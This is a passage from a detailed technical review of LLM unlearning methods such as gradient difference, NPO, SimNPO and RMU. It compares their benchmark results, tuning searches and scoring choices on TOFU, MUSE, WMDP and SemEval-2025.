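| NPO, before mixing | 0.499 | 0.089 |
| KL, after mixing | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| NPO, after mixing | 0.721 | 0.110 |

Before mixing, KL forgets more but NPO retains more, so the choice between them depends on the relative importance of forgetting and retention. After mixing, both retain the same amount, and KL forgets slightly more.

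KL can recover a lot of retention without recovering the forgotten answers. If both scores changed linearly with $\alpha$, restoring KL's retention to 0.721 would need $\alpha \approx 0.17$ and would leave a forget-set score of 0.64, but the measured score is 0.095. As the weights move from the original to the unlearned ones, the model evidently loses most of the forget set well before it loses most of the rest.

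### The search and the results

Wang and colleagues used TOFU with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data to forget. They trained every method for five epochs at a fixed learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$ for Phi-1.5 and $10^{-5}$ for Llama-2-7B, so the main comparison only partly tunes the methods. For gradient difference and KL, they tried eight retain weights from 1 to 100. For NPO, they tried ten values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 10 with the retain weight at 1, then the eight retain weights with $\beta$ at 0.5. For RMU, they tried seven steering coefficients at each of three layers. Gradient difference had 8 configurations, NPO had 18 and RMU had 21, so gradient difference did not benefit from a larger search.

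The recommended settings are $\lambda = 2$ for gradient difference, $\lambda = 10$ for KL, and $\lambda = 20$ with $\beta = 0.5$ for NPO. The table gives ES on the forget set after mixing, with ES on the retain set in brackets.

| Method | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 (0.44) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.53 (0.44) | 0.80 (0.83) | 0.77 (0.83) | 0.83 (0.83) |
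| Gradient ascent | 0.37 (0.43) | 0.30 (0.45) | 0.25 (0.38) | 0.13 (0.75) | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.49 (0.70) |
| Gradient difference | 0.34 (0.42) | 0.41 (0.39) | 0.49 (0.45) | 0.03 (0.75) | 0.34 (0.74) | 0.10 (0.78) |
| KL | 0.21 (0.42) | 0.38 (0.38) | 0.49 (0.44) | 0.05 (0.73) | 0.10 (0.72) | 0.28 (0.78) |
| NPO | 0.13 (0.44) | 0.38 (0.44) | 0.35 (0.41) | 0.25 (0.74) | 0.11 (0.72) | 0.37 (0.78) |
| RMU | 0.47 (0.42) | 0.43 (0.44) | 0.52 (0.44) | 0.51 (0.76) | 0.40 (0.71) | 0.75 (0.79) |

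The best evidence for gradient difference is the 10% task on Llama-2-7B, where it, KL and NPO all ended at a retention of almost exactly 0.777. Gradient difference left 0.10 of the forget set, compared with 0.28 for KL and 0.37 for NPO. It also came first on the 1% task with Llama-2-7B, but NPO beat it on the 5% task and on all three Phi-1.5 tasks. KL did better against NPO than gradient difference did, beating NPO on all three Llama-2-7B tasks and tying with it on one Phi-1.5 task.

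Wang and colleagues also scored the models on reworded versions of the questions. On these, the clear lead on the 10% Llama-2-7B task disappears. Gradient difference leaves 0.120, while KL and NPO each leave 0.124, and NPO retains slightly more than the other two. On Phi-1.5, the rewording helps gradient difference, which leaves only 0.005 on the 5% task and 0.035 on the 10% task, the best scores on those tasks. Across both kinds of question, gradient difference beats NPO in 5 of 12 comparisons, and KL beats NPO in 8.

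RMU lost to both gradient difference and KL in all 12 cases, but these results are poor evidence against a well-tuned RMU. Every RMU model had an ES of zero on the retain set before mixing, so unlearning had badly damaged the models. This did not happen in the WMDP paper's own run. The search here never varied RMU's retain weight, and it missed a better setting than the one in the table. On the 1% Llama-2-7B task, a deeper layer with a coefficient of 7 left 0.33 of the forget set rather than 0.51, at almost the same retention.

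The NPO search has a gap too. NPO and KL use the same retain term in this study, so NPO turns into KL as $\beta$ approaches zero. The sweeps on the 1% Llama-2-7B task confirm this. With a retain weight of 1, NPO at $\beta = 0.05$ left 0.126 and KL left 0.131, both at a retention of 0.766. Raising the retain weight to 20 improved KL to 0.012. NPO was never run with both a small $\beta$ and a weight that large, because $\beta$ was fixed at 0.5 before the weight was raised. KL's wide lead on this task is therefore at least partly a product of the search.

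### How much of the gain came from tuning

The headline claim is that tuning explains the recovery of the older methods. The sweeps can test this because they include results at the inherited retain weight of 1. All scores below are ES on the forget set for Llama-2-7B after mixing.

| Method and retain weight | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, λ = 1 | 0.087 | 0.436 | 0.293 |
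| Gradient difference, λ = 2 | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 |
| NPO, λ = 1 | 0.313 | 0.606 | 0.614 |
| NPO, λ = 20 | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 |

Tuning helped gradient difference, but it helped NPO at least as much on every task. Gradient difference already led on all three tasks at a weight of 1, and it lost its lead on the 5% task after tuning. It was competitive mainly because of the mixing. Before mixing, it had lost too much performance on the retain set to compete. In the 2024 version, which used a weight of 1, its unmixed retain-set scores were 0.30, 0.32 and 0 across the three Llama-2-7B tasks, compared with 0.91 for the original model.

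The opening example in Wang and colleagues' paper also narrows the claim. NPO beats gradient ascent there after mixing, but NPO ran with a retain term and plain gradient ascent has no retain weight to tune. The example therefore compares training with and without a retain term as much as it compares two ways of forgetting. In the full results, the two methods win three tasks each on the original questions, but NPO wins five of six on the reworded ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent overfits to the exact wording, and they call a retain term indispensable. So the promising "variants" are gradient difference and KL, not gradient ascent itself.

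Small differences between these scores mean little. The sweeps include NPO with $\beta = 0.5$ and a retain weight of 1 twice, and on the 5% Llama-2-7B task the two entries are 0.497 and 0.606. That gap is seven times as large as KL's lead over NPO in the worked example. The scores also vary erratically with the retain weight. On the same task, gradient difference scores 0.34 at a weight of 2, 0.09 at 4 (which would have matched KL) and 0.45 at 10.

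### Whether mixing favours some methods

Wang and colleagues decided against equalizing retention by adjusting each method's hyperparameters because this needs a new training run for every adjustment, works differently for each method and often fails to reach the desired retention. In the 2024 version, they also tried capping the forget-set loss and stopping early, and found that mixing gave smoother control than either. These are good practical reasons for mixing, but they don't make it neutral between methods.

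Mixing the weights helps most when a method removes too much. On the 1% Llama-2-7B task, gradient ascent left a model that could reproduce almost nothing from either the forget set or the retain set. Mixing raised its retention to 0.75 with only 0.13 of the forget set recovered, which is better than NPO's result. NPO has less to gain because its own loss slows the unlearning. On the 5% task, the weights on its gradient fell to about zero soon after the first epoch, which Wang and colleagues describe as a kind of early stopping. The comparison is therefore between methods combined with mixing, which is fair to someone who would also mix the weights before deploying the model, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Someone who deploys the unlearned weights directly would get very different results.

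Comparing methods at equal retention after mixing also does not show the best forgetting each can achieve at that retention, because better models can lie off the straight line between the two sets of weights. When KL stopped after two epochs rather than five on the 5% task, the mixed model left 0.02 of the forget set at a retention of 0.79, while the five-epoch run left 0.10 at 0.72.

Retention was also not always equal. It fell below the stated threshold in 13 of the 36 results on the original questions, including the "I don't know" method. This may be because the published search procedure returns the last mixture it tried even if that mixture failed. On the 10% Phi-1.5 task, retention is 0.38 for gradient ascent and 0.45 for gradient difference, so gradient ascent's apparent easy win is not at equal retention.

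The ranking also depends on the threshold, although Wang and colleagues say it doesn't. They repeated the 5% task with $\tau$ at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. On Llama-2-7B, gradient difference left almost nothing at the two lower thresholds, while NPO left 0.19 and 0.28. At 0.9, gradient difference left 0.33 and NPO 0.12. Part of the reversal comes from a limit of the procedure, which can restore retention but not reduce it. NPO kept more than the lower thresholds required, so there it was compared at a higher retention than gradient difference.

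### Simple changes that improved KL

Wang and colleagues then tried five inexpensive changes on KL: a different learning rate, a different batch size, fewer epochs, temperature scaling and loss selection. Temperature scaling divides the raw token scores $z_i$ by a constant $\chi$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\chi}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\chi}}.$$

With $\chi$ above 1, the probabilities are closer together. They applied this only to the forgetting term, to limit how strongly it changes the model. Loss selection instead updates the model on only part of each answer, leaving out tokens already unlearned.

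They recommend temperature scaling by default, with some tuning of epochs and batch size, but their results support stopping early more strongly. With the best number of epochs for each task, the mixed models forgot more on five of the six tasks and never retained less. Temperature scaling cut the score on the 10% Llama-2-7B task from 0.28 to 0.07, but retention also fell, from 0.78 to 0.69. On the original questions, it made the result worse on four of the six tasks, though only slightly on two of them. On reworded questions, it improved five of six scores. Changing the batch size gave smaller gains, some of them at lower retention. A different learning rate made little difference, and loss selection was harmful on Llama-2-7B. They didn't apply any of these changes to NPO, so the improved KL scores shouldn't count as further wins over it.

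### Later tests of the claim

The strongest independent support came from a competition with more than 100 submissions from 24 teams, reported in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Teams had to make models forget invented stories, invented personal details and real biographies. They submitted code, not finished models, and the organizers ran it on forget and retain sets that the teams had never seen. This prevented anyone from tuning on the test data or retraining from scratch.

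Gradient difference won with both the 7-billion and the 1-billion-parameter model. The organizers' own baselines, which included gradient difference, used one inherited learning rate for both models, which made the larger model forget too much and the smaller one too little. The winning team trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of all the weights, and mixed chunks of the forget set with a large resampled retain set. Because of these other changes, the result shows that a careful version of gradient difference can perform well, but not how much of its success came from tuning the retain weight. Teams also developed their entries independently, without equal search budgets.

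The final score averages forgetting and retention on the task, resistance to membership inference, and general knowledge. The winning margin on the larger model, 0.706 to 0.487, depends heavily on one of these measures.

| Entry, 7B model | Task score | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference with adapters | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| Merged model | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |

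Without membership inference, the merged model would have won by 0.71 to 0.64. Its membership inference score of 0.048 means that an attacker could separate forgotten documents from unseen ones almost perfectly, so the measure belongs in the overall score. The winner also lost about five points of MMLU accuracy, given that the organizers' cutoff of 0.371 was 75% of the original model's accuracy, which was therefore about 0.495. Another entry based on gradient difference scored slightly higher overall, at 0.711, but its MMLU accuracy of 0.275 disqualified it.

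The runner-up, described in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), merged two unlearned models with different hyperparameters, so that one model's excessive forgetting would offset the other's insufficient forgetting. The merged model's poor membership score shows that a model can look balanced on task questions and still reveal what was removed.

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) puts a forget question and a retain question into the same prompt and reports that simple approaches such as gradient ascent often match or beat more recent methods. Its results support this less strongly than its summary suggests. The scores give the share of the original model's answer that the unlearned model still reproduces. When the questions are asked separately on WMDP, gradient ascent reproduces 12% on forget questions and 23% on retain questions, while NPO reproduces 8% and 19%. Gradient ascent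 therefore retains more and NPO forgets more, as also happens on RWKU, and *BLUR* reports no scores at equal retention to show which is better. With the combined questions, gradient ascent retains more than NPO on RWKU, but both retain about 6% on WMDP.

Question format can also affect the ranking. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a comparison of twelve methods, models trained with NPO keep their general ability on multiple-choice questions but do much worse on questions that require a written answer.

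*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) suggests that training data is another reason baselines look weak. It introduces a dataset of real-world facts whose retain questions vary in how closely they resemble the forget questions. With this training data instead of an older set, every method tested except RMU both forgot more and retained more. The paper's own new method, JensUn++, still scored best on both.

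## SimNPO and the losses that reweight gradient ascent

Gradient difference weights every forget-set answer equally at every step. NPO lowers an answer's weight as the model becomes less likely to give it, and many later losses set the weight by some other rule. SimNPO is the strongest case among them because it is newer than NPO and simpler, since it doesn't need the original model during training. Fan, Liu and colleagues, including three of NPO's four inventors, introduced it in *Simplicity Prevails* (2024).

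### Reference model bias

NPO weights an answer by how far its probability has fallen since unlearning began. Fan and colleagues argue that the weight should instead depend on how likely the answer still is, because answers start from different probabilities. They call NPO's reliance on the starting probability reference model bias. Suppose the original model gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and another 0.005. When both have fallen to a hundredth of their starting values, NPO gives them the same weight, although the first is still as likely as the second was at the start. The well-memorized answer therefore gets too little weight and the other too much.

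To test this, they trained a model on only half of TOFU's 5% forget set, then used NPO and SimNPO to unlearn both halves. NPO's forget quality was close to zero on the half the model had memorized and 0.47 on the other. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both and kept more utility, 0.57 against NPO's 0.49. The test is extreme because the model had never seen the second half. In the ordinary TOFU task, the model starts with an average probability score of 0.99 on the forget set, so there is little variation in memorization for a better weighting to use.

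On the ordinary 5% task, NPO had a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. Both scores pass easily, but the difference fits the argument that NPO unlearns shorter answers less well. Fan and colleagues also object that NPO starts out as gradient ascent, and in their runs it lost more utility than SimNPO in the early epochs.

### The loss and its weight

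Let $|y|$ be the number of tokens in an answer and $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ the geometric mean of their probabilities. The SimNPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\gamma}\,\bar p^{\,\beta}\right)\right].$$

The margin $\gamma$ makes the forgetting stricter. Fan and colleagues set it to zero by default, because larger values reduced utility. The loss is then NPO's with $\bar p$ in place of the ratio $r$, so the same chain rule gives the gradient. The only new step is that $\nabla_\theta \log \bar p = \frac{1}{|y|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which puts the length into the weight:

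$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

The table gives the weights for two answers, one of 10 tokens and one of 50, in which every token has a probability of 0.9 before unlearning. It shows them at the start and after each token has become half as likely, with $\beta = 0.1$ for NPO and $\beta = 2.5$ for SimNPO. Both values of $\beta$ are within the ranges that Fan and colleagues searched.

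| Method and stage | 10-token answer | 50-token answer | Short answer's weight relative to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, tokens half as likely | 0.67 | 0.06 | 11 |
| SimNPO, start | 0.087 | 0.017 | 5 |
| SimNPO, tokens half as likely | 0.024 | 0.005 | 5 |

At first, NPO gives both answers the same weight per token, so the long one gets five times the total weight. Later, NPO reduces the long answer's weight almost to zero. SimNPO keeps the short answer's weight per token at five times the long one's, so the two answers count about equally. In a simplified linear model, Fan and colleagues find that NPO needs fewer steps to unlearn a longer answer, while SimNPO needs about the same number at any length.

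SimNPO's weights are also much smaller overall because it divides by length, but the retain term doesn't shrink with them. Any given retain weight therefore counts for more than it would in NPO, which complicates comparing the two.

### How SimNPO's rivals were tuned

Fan and colleagues tested SimNPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B and on both parts of MUSE. In the table, retained knowledge is the MUSE score on questions about the retain set.

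| Method | TOFU 5%, forget quality | TOFU 5%, utility | TOFU 10%, forget quality | TOFU 10%, utility | MUSE News, retained knowledge | MUSE Books, retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 39.7 | 48.3 |

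Gradient difference ran at inherited settings throughout, so its poor scores are weak evidence of how a tuned version could perform. On MUSE, NPO also kept the benchmark's settings, while SimNPO had a search over $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the retain weight. SimNPO's twofold lead on Books is therefore over an untuned version of NPO.

On TOFU, Fan and colleagues did tune NPO, trying values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 and retain weights from 0.5 to 1.5, and picking the best of up to 20 epochs. For SimNPO, they tried retain weights from 0.05 to 0.25, which are higher than NPO's relative to the forget weight. With a 30-token answer and the values used above, SimNPO's forget weight starts at about 0.029, so its retain weights are 1.7 to 8.6 times as large. Fan and colleagues didn't try retain weights above 1.5 for NPO, although Zhang and colleagues had got both better forgetting and higher utility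 at a weight of 2.

This may explain much of SimNPO's clearest win on TOFU, its seven-point lead in utility on the 10% task. Most of that lead comes from the retained authors, where the probability of the right answer was 0.76 with SimNPO and 0.46 with NPO. A heavier retain weight would produce the same pattern. Both methods' forget weights fall during training, so the calculation only describes the start, but that is also when Fan and colleagues say NPO damages the model. On the 5% task, both methods pass the forgetting test easily and their utility differs by 0.01, so there is less to explain.

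On WMDP, SimNPO and NPO had the same search over learning rates and $\beta$, with the retain weight fixed at 5. Both lowered accuracy on hazardous biology to 26%, about chance. SimNPO kept an MMLU score of 0.48 and NPO 0.44, compared with 0.59 for the original model. RMU lowered biology accuracy only to 32% but kept an MMLU score of 0.57.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that nothing in the SimNPO loss limits how far the model moves from the original, so utility falls sharply even with a retain term. Fan and colleagues found that this distance grew slowly on TOFU, at about the same rate as with NPO. On WMDP, however, SimNPO lost 11 points of MMLU, and they concede that it hasn't solved the trade-off between forgetting and utility there. NPO, whose loss does compare the model with the original, lost 15 points, so the lack of that comparison can't be the main cause of SimNPO's drop.

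A toy experiment gives cleaner evidence for the length argument. Fan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on random sequences of states, then had it unlearn some sequences of length 20 and some of length 5. They searched over $\beta$ for both NPO and SimNPO and apparently used no retain term, so the retain weight can't have favoured either method. To match a retrained model's forgetting of the short sequences, NPO had to do more damage to the retained ones than SimNPO did.

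Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tuned all three methods before testing an add-on of their own. For gradient difference they searched over the forget weight, and for NPO and SimNPO over $\beta$, with equal weights on forgetting and retaining. Their summary score is the harmonic mean of retention and the progress that the model has made from its original state towards the retrained one. Without the add-on, the scores were:

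| Benchmark and model | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.742 | 0.774 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.684 | 0.686 | 0.713 |
| MUSE Books, Llama-2-7B | 0.411 | 0.432 | 0.740 |
| MUSE News, Llama-2-7B | 0.476 | 0.526 | 0.461 |

SimNPO keeps a small lead on TOFU and a very large one on Books, but it comes last on News. Passage length may explain the Books result, because the forget set there consists of long passages. If each token in a 1,000-token passage becomes just 10% less likely, NPO's weight falls to 0.01 at $\beta = 0.05$, the value Tang and Khanna chose. NPO would then stop forgetting almost immediately, and Tang and Khanna's NPO model did still reproduce much of the text. But in Fan and colleagues' run, NPO completely erased the books' wording, so other settings must also matter.

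These runs support a newer method over two simple baselines on three of the four tests, though NPO was again not tried with a higher retain weight. They also cast doubt on the near-perfect forget quality reported for SimNPO. In Tang and Khanna's TOFU runs, SimNPO's forget quality was about $4\times10^{-6}$ on the larger model and $7\times10^{-9}$ on the smaller, far below the pass mark of 0.05.

### Weighted, normalized and smoothed ascent

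Most of the later losses fit one formula. If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token of a forget-set answer, given the tokens before it, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\sum_i w_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_i\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

Gradient difference has $w_i = 1$. NPO and SimNPO give every token in an answer the same weight.

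Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), weights each token's loss by $w_i = p_i^\alpha$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives that token. The weight counteracts the factor $1/p_i$ in the gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log p_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\nabla_\theta p_i$. This factor grows as $p_i$ falls, so plain gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely. At $\alpha = 1$, the weight cancels $1/p_i$, and WGA lowers the probability itself rather than its logarithm. Training has to treat the weight as a constant. Otherwise it would minimize $p_i \log p_i$, which is lowest at $p_i \approx 0.37$, and would raise the probability of any token below that value.

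SatImp extends WGA with a second factor, $w_i = p_i^{a}(1-p_i)^{b}$, so tokens that the model is nearly certain of also count for less. Normalized gradient difference leaves the tokens alone and changes the balance between the two terms. It divides the forget gradient and the retain gradient each by its own length before combining them. Apart from the overall scale, this is gradient difference with a retain weight recalculated at every step as

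$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{forget}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{retain}} \rVert}.$$

The forget term then can't overwhelm the retain term however large its gradient becomes.

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces label-smoothed ascent, or SGA. SGA pairs each forget example with $K-1$ "normal" examples and sets their mixture with a smoothing rate $r$ (unrelated to NPO's ratio). On TOFU, the normal examples are the most similar questions in the retain set, or a stock "I don't know" if none is close enough. The forget example gets the coefficient $-\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}r\right)$ and each normal example gets $-\frac{r}{K}$, where a negative coefficient means forgetting and a positive one means learning.

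The best results came at negative rates. If $m = \frac{K-1}{K}|r|$, the method then forgets with weight $1+m$ and learns the normal examples with total weight $m$. That is gradient difference with

$$\lambda = \frac{m}{1+m},$$

which is always below 1. With $K = 5$ and $r = -4$, for instance, $\lambda$ is about 0.76. What SGA adds on TOFU is the choice of retain examples.

The table compares the reported gains of SimNPO, WGA and SGA.

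| Loss | What it changes | Reported gain | Baseline settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Weight of each answer, by length and mean token probability | TOFU 10%: utility of 0.62, against 0.55 for NPO and 0.54 for gradient difference | NPO searched over low retain weights; gradient difference at inherited settings |
| WGA | Weight of each token, by its probability | TOFU 5%: considerably less damage to other data than gradient ascent | Gradient ascent run for five full epochs |
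| SGA | Choice of retain examples and their weight | TOFU 1%: forget quality on OPT-2.7B of 0.40, against 0.10 for gradient difference | One result per baseline, nine smoothing rates for SGA |

SGA's gain is the least secure. On Llama-2-7B, its best forget quality was 0.0068, a failing score identical to those of gradient ascent and gradient difference. On Phi-1.5, SGA reached 0.097 and gradient ascent 0.054. These are adjacent possible p-values, since the test can return only certain values with just 40 questions in the forget set. SGA's lead on OPT-2.7B is larger, but Pang and colleagues chose the best of nine rates using the same score they report.

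### New methods or new settings

All these losses except normalized gradient difference reduce to plain or nearly plain gradient ascent at some setting. WGA does so at $\alpha = 0$, SatImp at $a = b = 0$ and SGA at $r = 0$. NPO and SimNPO do so in the limit as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. In that limit, NPO with a retain term becomes gradient difference, and Fan and colleagues show that SimNPO becomes gradient difference with each answer's weight divided by its length. If all the answers had the same length, SimNPO's limit would be gradient difference with a larger retain weight.

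They also tested that limit, length-weighted gradient difference, on the 5% TOFU task. It had much better forget quality than ordinary gradient difference, which they take as evidence for normalizing by length. But dividing by length also weakens the forget term as a whole. Separating the two effects would take a third run that divides every forget weight by the same constant.

Reweighting can still change how hard the loss pushes on some tokens or answers relative to others, which no choice of $\lambda$ can do. Suppose one token of an answer has fallen to a probability of 0.01 and another is still at 0.9. Gradient ascent multiplies the gradients of these probabilities by 100 and 1.1, so it pushes 90 times as hard on the less likely token. Changing $\lambda$ or the learning rate doesn't change that ratio, and early stopping ends the push on both tokens at once. WGA with $\alpha = 1$ makes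 the two factors equal. SimNPO can't reweight tokens within a single answer, but it can shift weight between long and short answers, or between well and poorly memorized ones.

How much reweighting helps depends on how uneven the forget set is. If the model forgot all the tokens at the same rate, their weights would fall together, and a suitable schedule for $\lambda$ would have the same effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues similarly say that WGA works like early stopping, and add that even ordinary gradient ascent can do more good than harm when its extent is well controlled. If a reweighted loss beats gradient ascent that ran too long, the gain could therefore come from the new weights or just from less ascent overall.

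A fair test would tune $\lambda$, the learning rate and the stopping point for gradient difference separately, then measure how much of the gain remains. None of the gains in the last table have been tested this way. Tang and Khanna's comparison comes closest for SimNPO because they tuned gradient difference's forget weight, but they fixed the learning rate and trained for ten epochs. Until someone runs the full test, it's safest to call these losses extensions of gradient difference with an extra setting. That setting may be worth having when answers differ a lot in length or memorization.

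No choice of loss weights controls which answers gain the probability that the expected answer loses. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that paraphrases of the expected answer often gain it. In one example on TOFU, an NPO model no longer gave the original sentence about the language an invented author writes in. It answered "She mainly writes in English", which is the fact it should have forgotten. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, so a standard score counted this as successful forgetting.

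### NPO variants built to resist relearning

Other variants keep NPO's weighting and add perturbations, noise or further penalties. Most aim to make relearning attacks harder. In these attacks, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few forget-set examples to bring back the rest. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven such variants with plain NPO in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, using Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's 10% task, before applying their own add-on.

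In the table, remaining memorization is the average of answer probability, word overlap, exact match and extraction strength on the forget set. Overlap after relearning compares the model's answers with the true ones after an attacker fine-tunes it on 20 forget-set examples. This comparison includes only questions the attacker didn't train on. Lower is better for both metrics.

| Method | Remaining memorization | Utility (higher is better) | Overlap after relearning |
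|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.357 | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | 0.533 | 0.594 | 0.458 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| LATNPO | 0.298 | 0.336 | 0.342 |
| ILUNPO | 0.300 | 0.337 | 0.343 |
| SWANPO | 0.300 | 0.338 | 0.349 |
| RNANPO | 0.277 | 0.323 | 0.366 |
| RSNPO | 0.528 | 0.500 | 0.442 |
| SAMNPO | 0.762 | 0.599 | 0.414 |
| CRNPO | 0.890 | 0.592 | 0.579 |

Four of the seven variants (LATNPO, ILUNPO, SWANPO and RNANPO) are within 0.02 of plain NPO on both forgetting measures and have slightly higher utility. They were designed to withstand relearning rather than to forget more, but on the relearning measure the best of them improves on NPO by only 0.006, and two do slightly worse.

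The other three have much higher utility, but they left far more of the forget set in place before any attack, and CRNPO had hardly unlearned at all. These results and SimNPO's worse score after relearning may reflect different trade-offs between forgetting and retention. Fan and colleagues found SimNPO more resistant than NPO, but with a different model and attack. Only a comparison that starts from equal forgetting or equal retention could show whether any of these changes makes a model more robust.

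Yin and colleagues offer an explanation for the similar results. At the most uncertain position in each answer, they measure the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right token and the most likely alternative. Across fourteen methods and three model sizes, the margin stayed above the retrained model's in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was a gradient difference run that had collapsed. In losses such as NPO, the weight that prevents collapse fades before the margin falls to the retrained model's level, while the retain term holds the margin up. Gradient difference has no such weight, yet its margin also usually stays above the retrained model's, so the fading can be only part of the cause.

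Their add-on keeps lowering the margin until it falls below the retrained model's. With one fixed configuration, it cut the average overlap after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18 across the fourteen methods. It also cut average utility from 0.27 to 0.11 when they scored both sets of models with the same software, so some of the resistance to relearning may come from damage to the model.

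## Eight methods with 27 tuning trials each

The comparison that counts most against simple baselines is by Dorna and colleagues, who gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each. They ran all eight on the same codebase, model and benchmark, then combined ten metrics into a score between 0 and 1. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52. NPO scored 0.15 and gradient difference 0.009. Wang, Han and colleagues had found almost the opposite, with gradient difference competitive with NPO and always ahead of RMU. The two studies differ most in how they treat a model that has forgotten too much.

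The comparison used the TOFU benchmark, with 20 authors to forget, and Llama-3.2-1B, on which one experiment takes about 15 minutes. It included gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and two methods based on refusals. IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know" to every question about the 20 authors, and IdkDPO trains it to prefer that reply to the old answer. AltPO, which Dorna and Mekala had earlier developed with other colleagues, replaces "I don't know" with a plausible false answer that the model wrote.

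The eighth method, UNDIAL, subtracts a fixed amount from the model's raw score for each token in the true answer, then trains the model to reproduce the resulting probabilities. Subtracting 3 divides the token's odds by $e^3$, or about 20, so the target for a token with a probability of 0.99 is 0.83. Subtracting 10 lowers the same token's target to less than 0.005. UNDIAL therefore has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent.

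### How ten metrics become one score

Four of the metrics measure what is left of the forget set. One is extraction strength (ES). Exact memorization (EM) is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true tokens before them. The other two are the probability of a reworded true answer (PP) and the truth ratio (TR), which divides that probability by the sum of itself and the probability of a wrong answer. Dorna and colleagues subtract each from 1 and take the harmonic mean:

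$$M = \text{HM}(1-\text{ES},\; 1-\text{EM},\; 1-\text{PP},\; 1-\text{TR}).$$

They call $M$ the memorization score, but a high value means that little memorization remains, so "forgetting score" is clearer.

The privacy score $P$ combines four membership inference attacks, which differ in how they turn token probabilities into a measure of confidence. Each attack gets a value from 0 to 1 for how closely its result on the unlearned model matches its result on the retrained one. The attacks also need text the models haven't seen, so the researchers had GPT-4 write about more fictional authors using TOFU's original prompts.

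Utility, $U$, combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of the model's answers about the forgotten authors, as judged by a classifier that detects gibberish. It is scaled so that the original model scores 1. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{U}}.$$

The last column of the table leaves out privacy and takes the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility alone.

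| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
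| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

(The paper's own table without privacy repeats 0.58 for the retrained model, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47.)

The retrained model's forgetting score is only 0.31 because a model that never saw an author still predicts many words of the answer correctly. A much higher score is a sign of over-unlearning. SimNPO, at 0.32, nearly matches the retrained model. But the overall score keeps rising with forgetting beyond that point. If the forgetting score were capped at 0.31, RMU's overall score would be 0.44 rather than 0.52, and SimNPO's would barely change. RMU's near-tie for first place therefore depends partly on forgetting more than a retrained model would.

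### Why gradient difference scores 0.009

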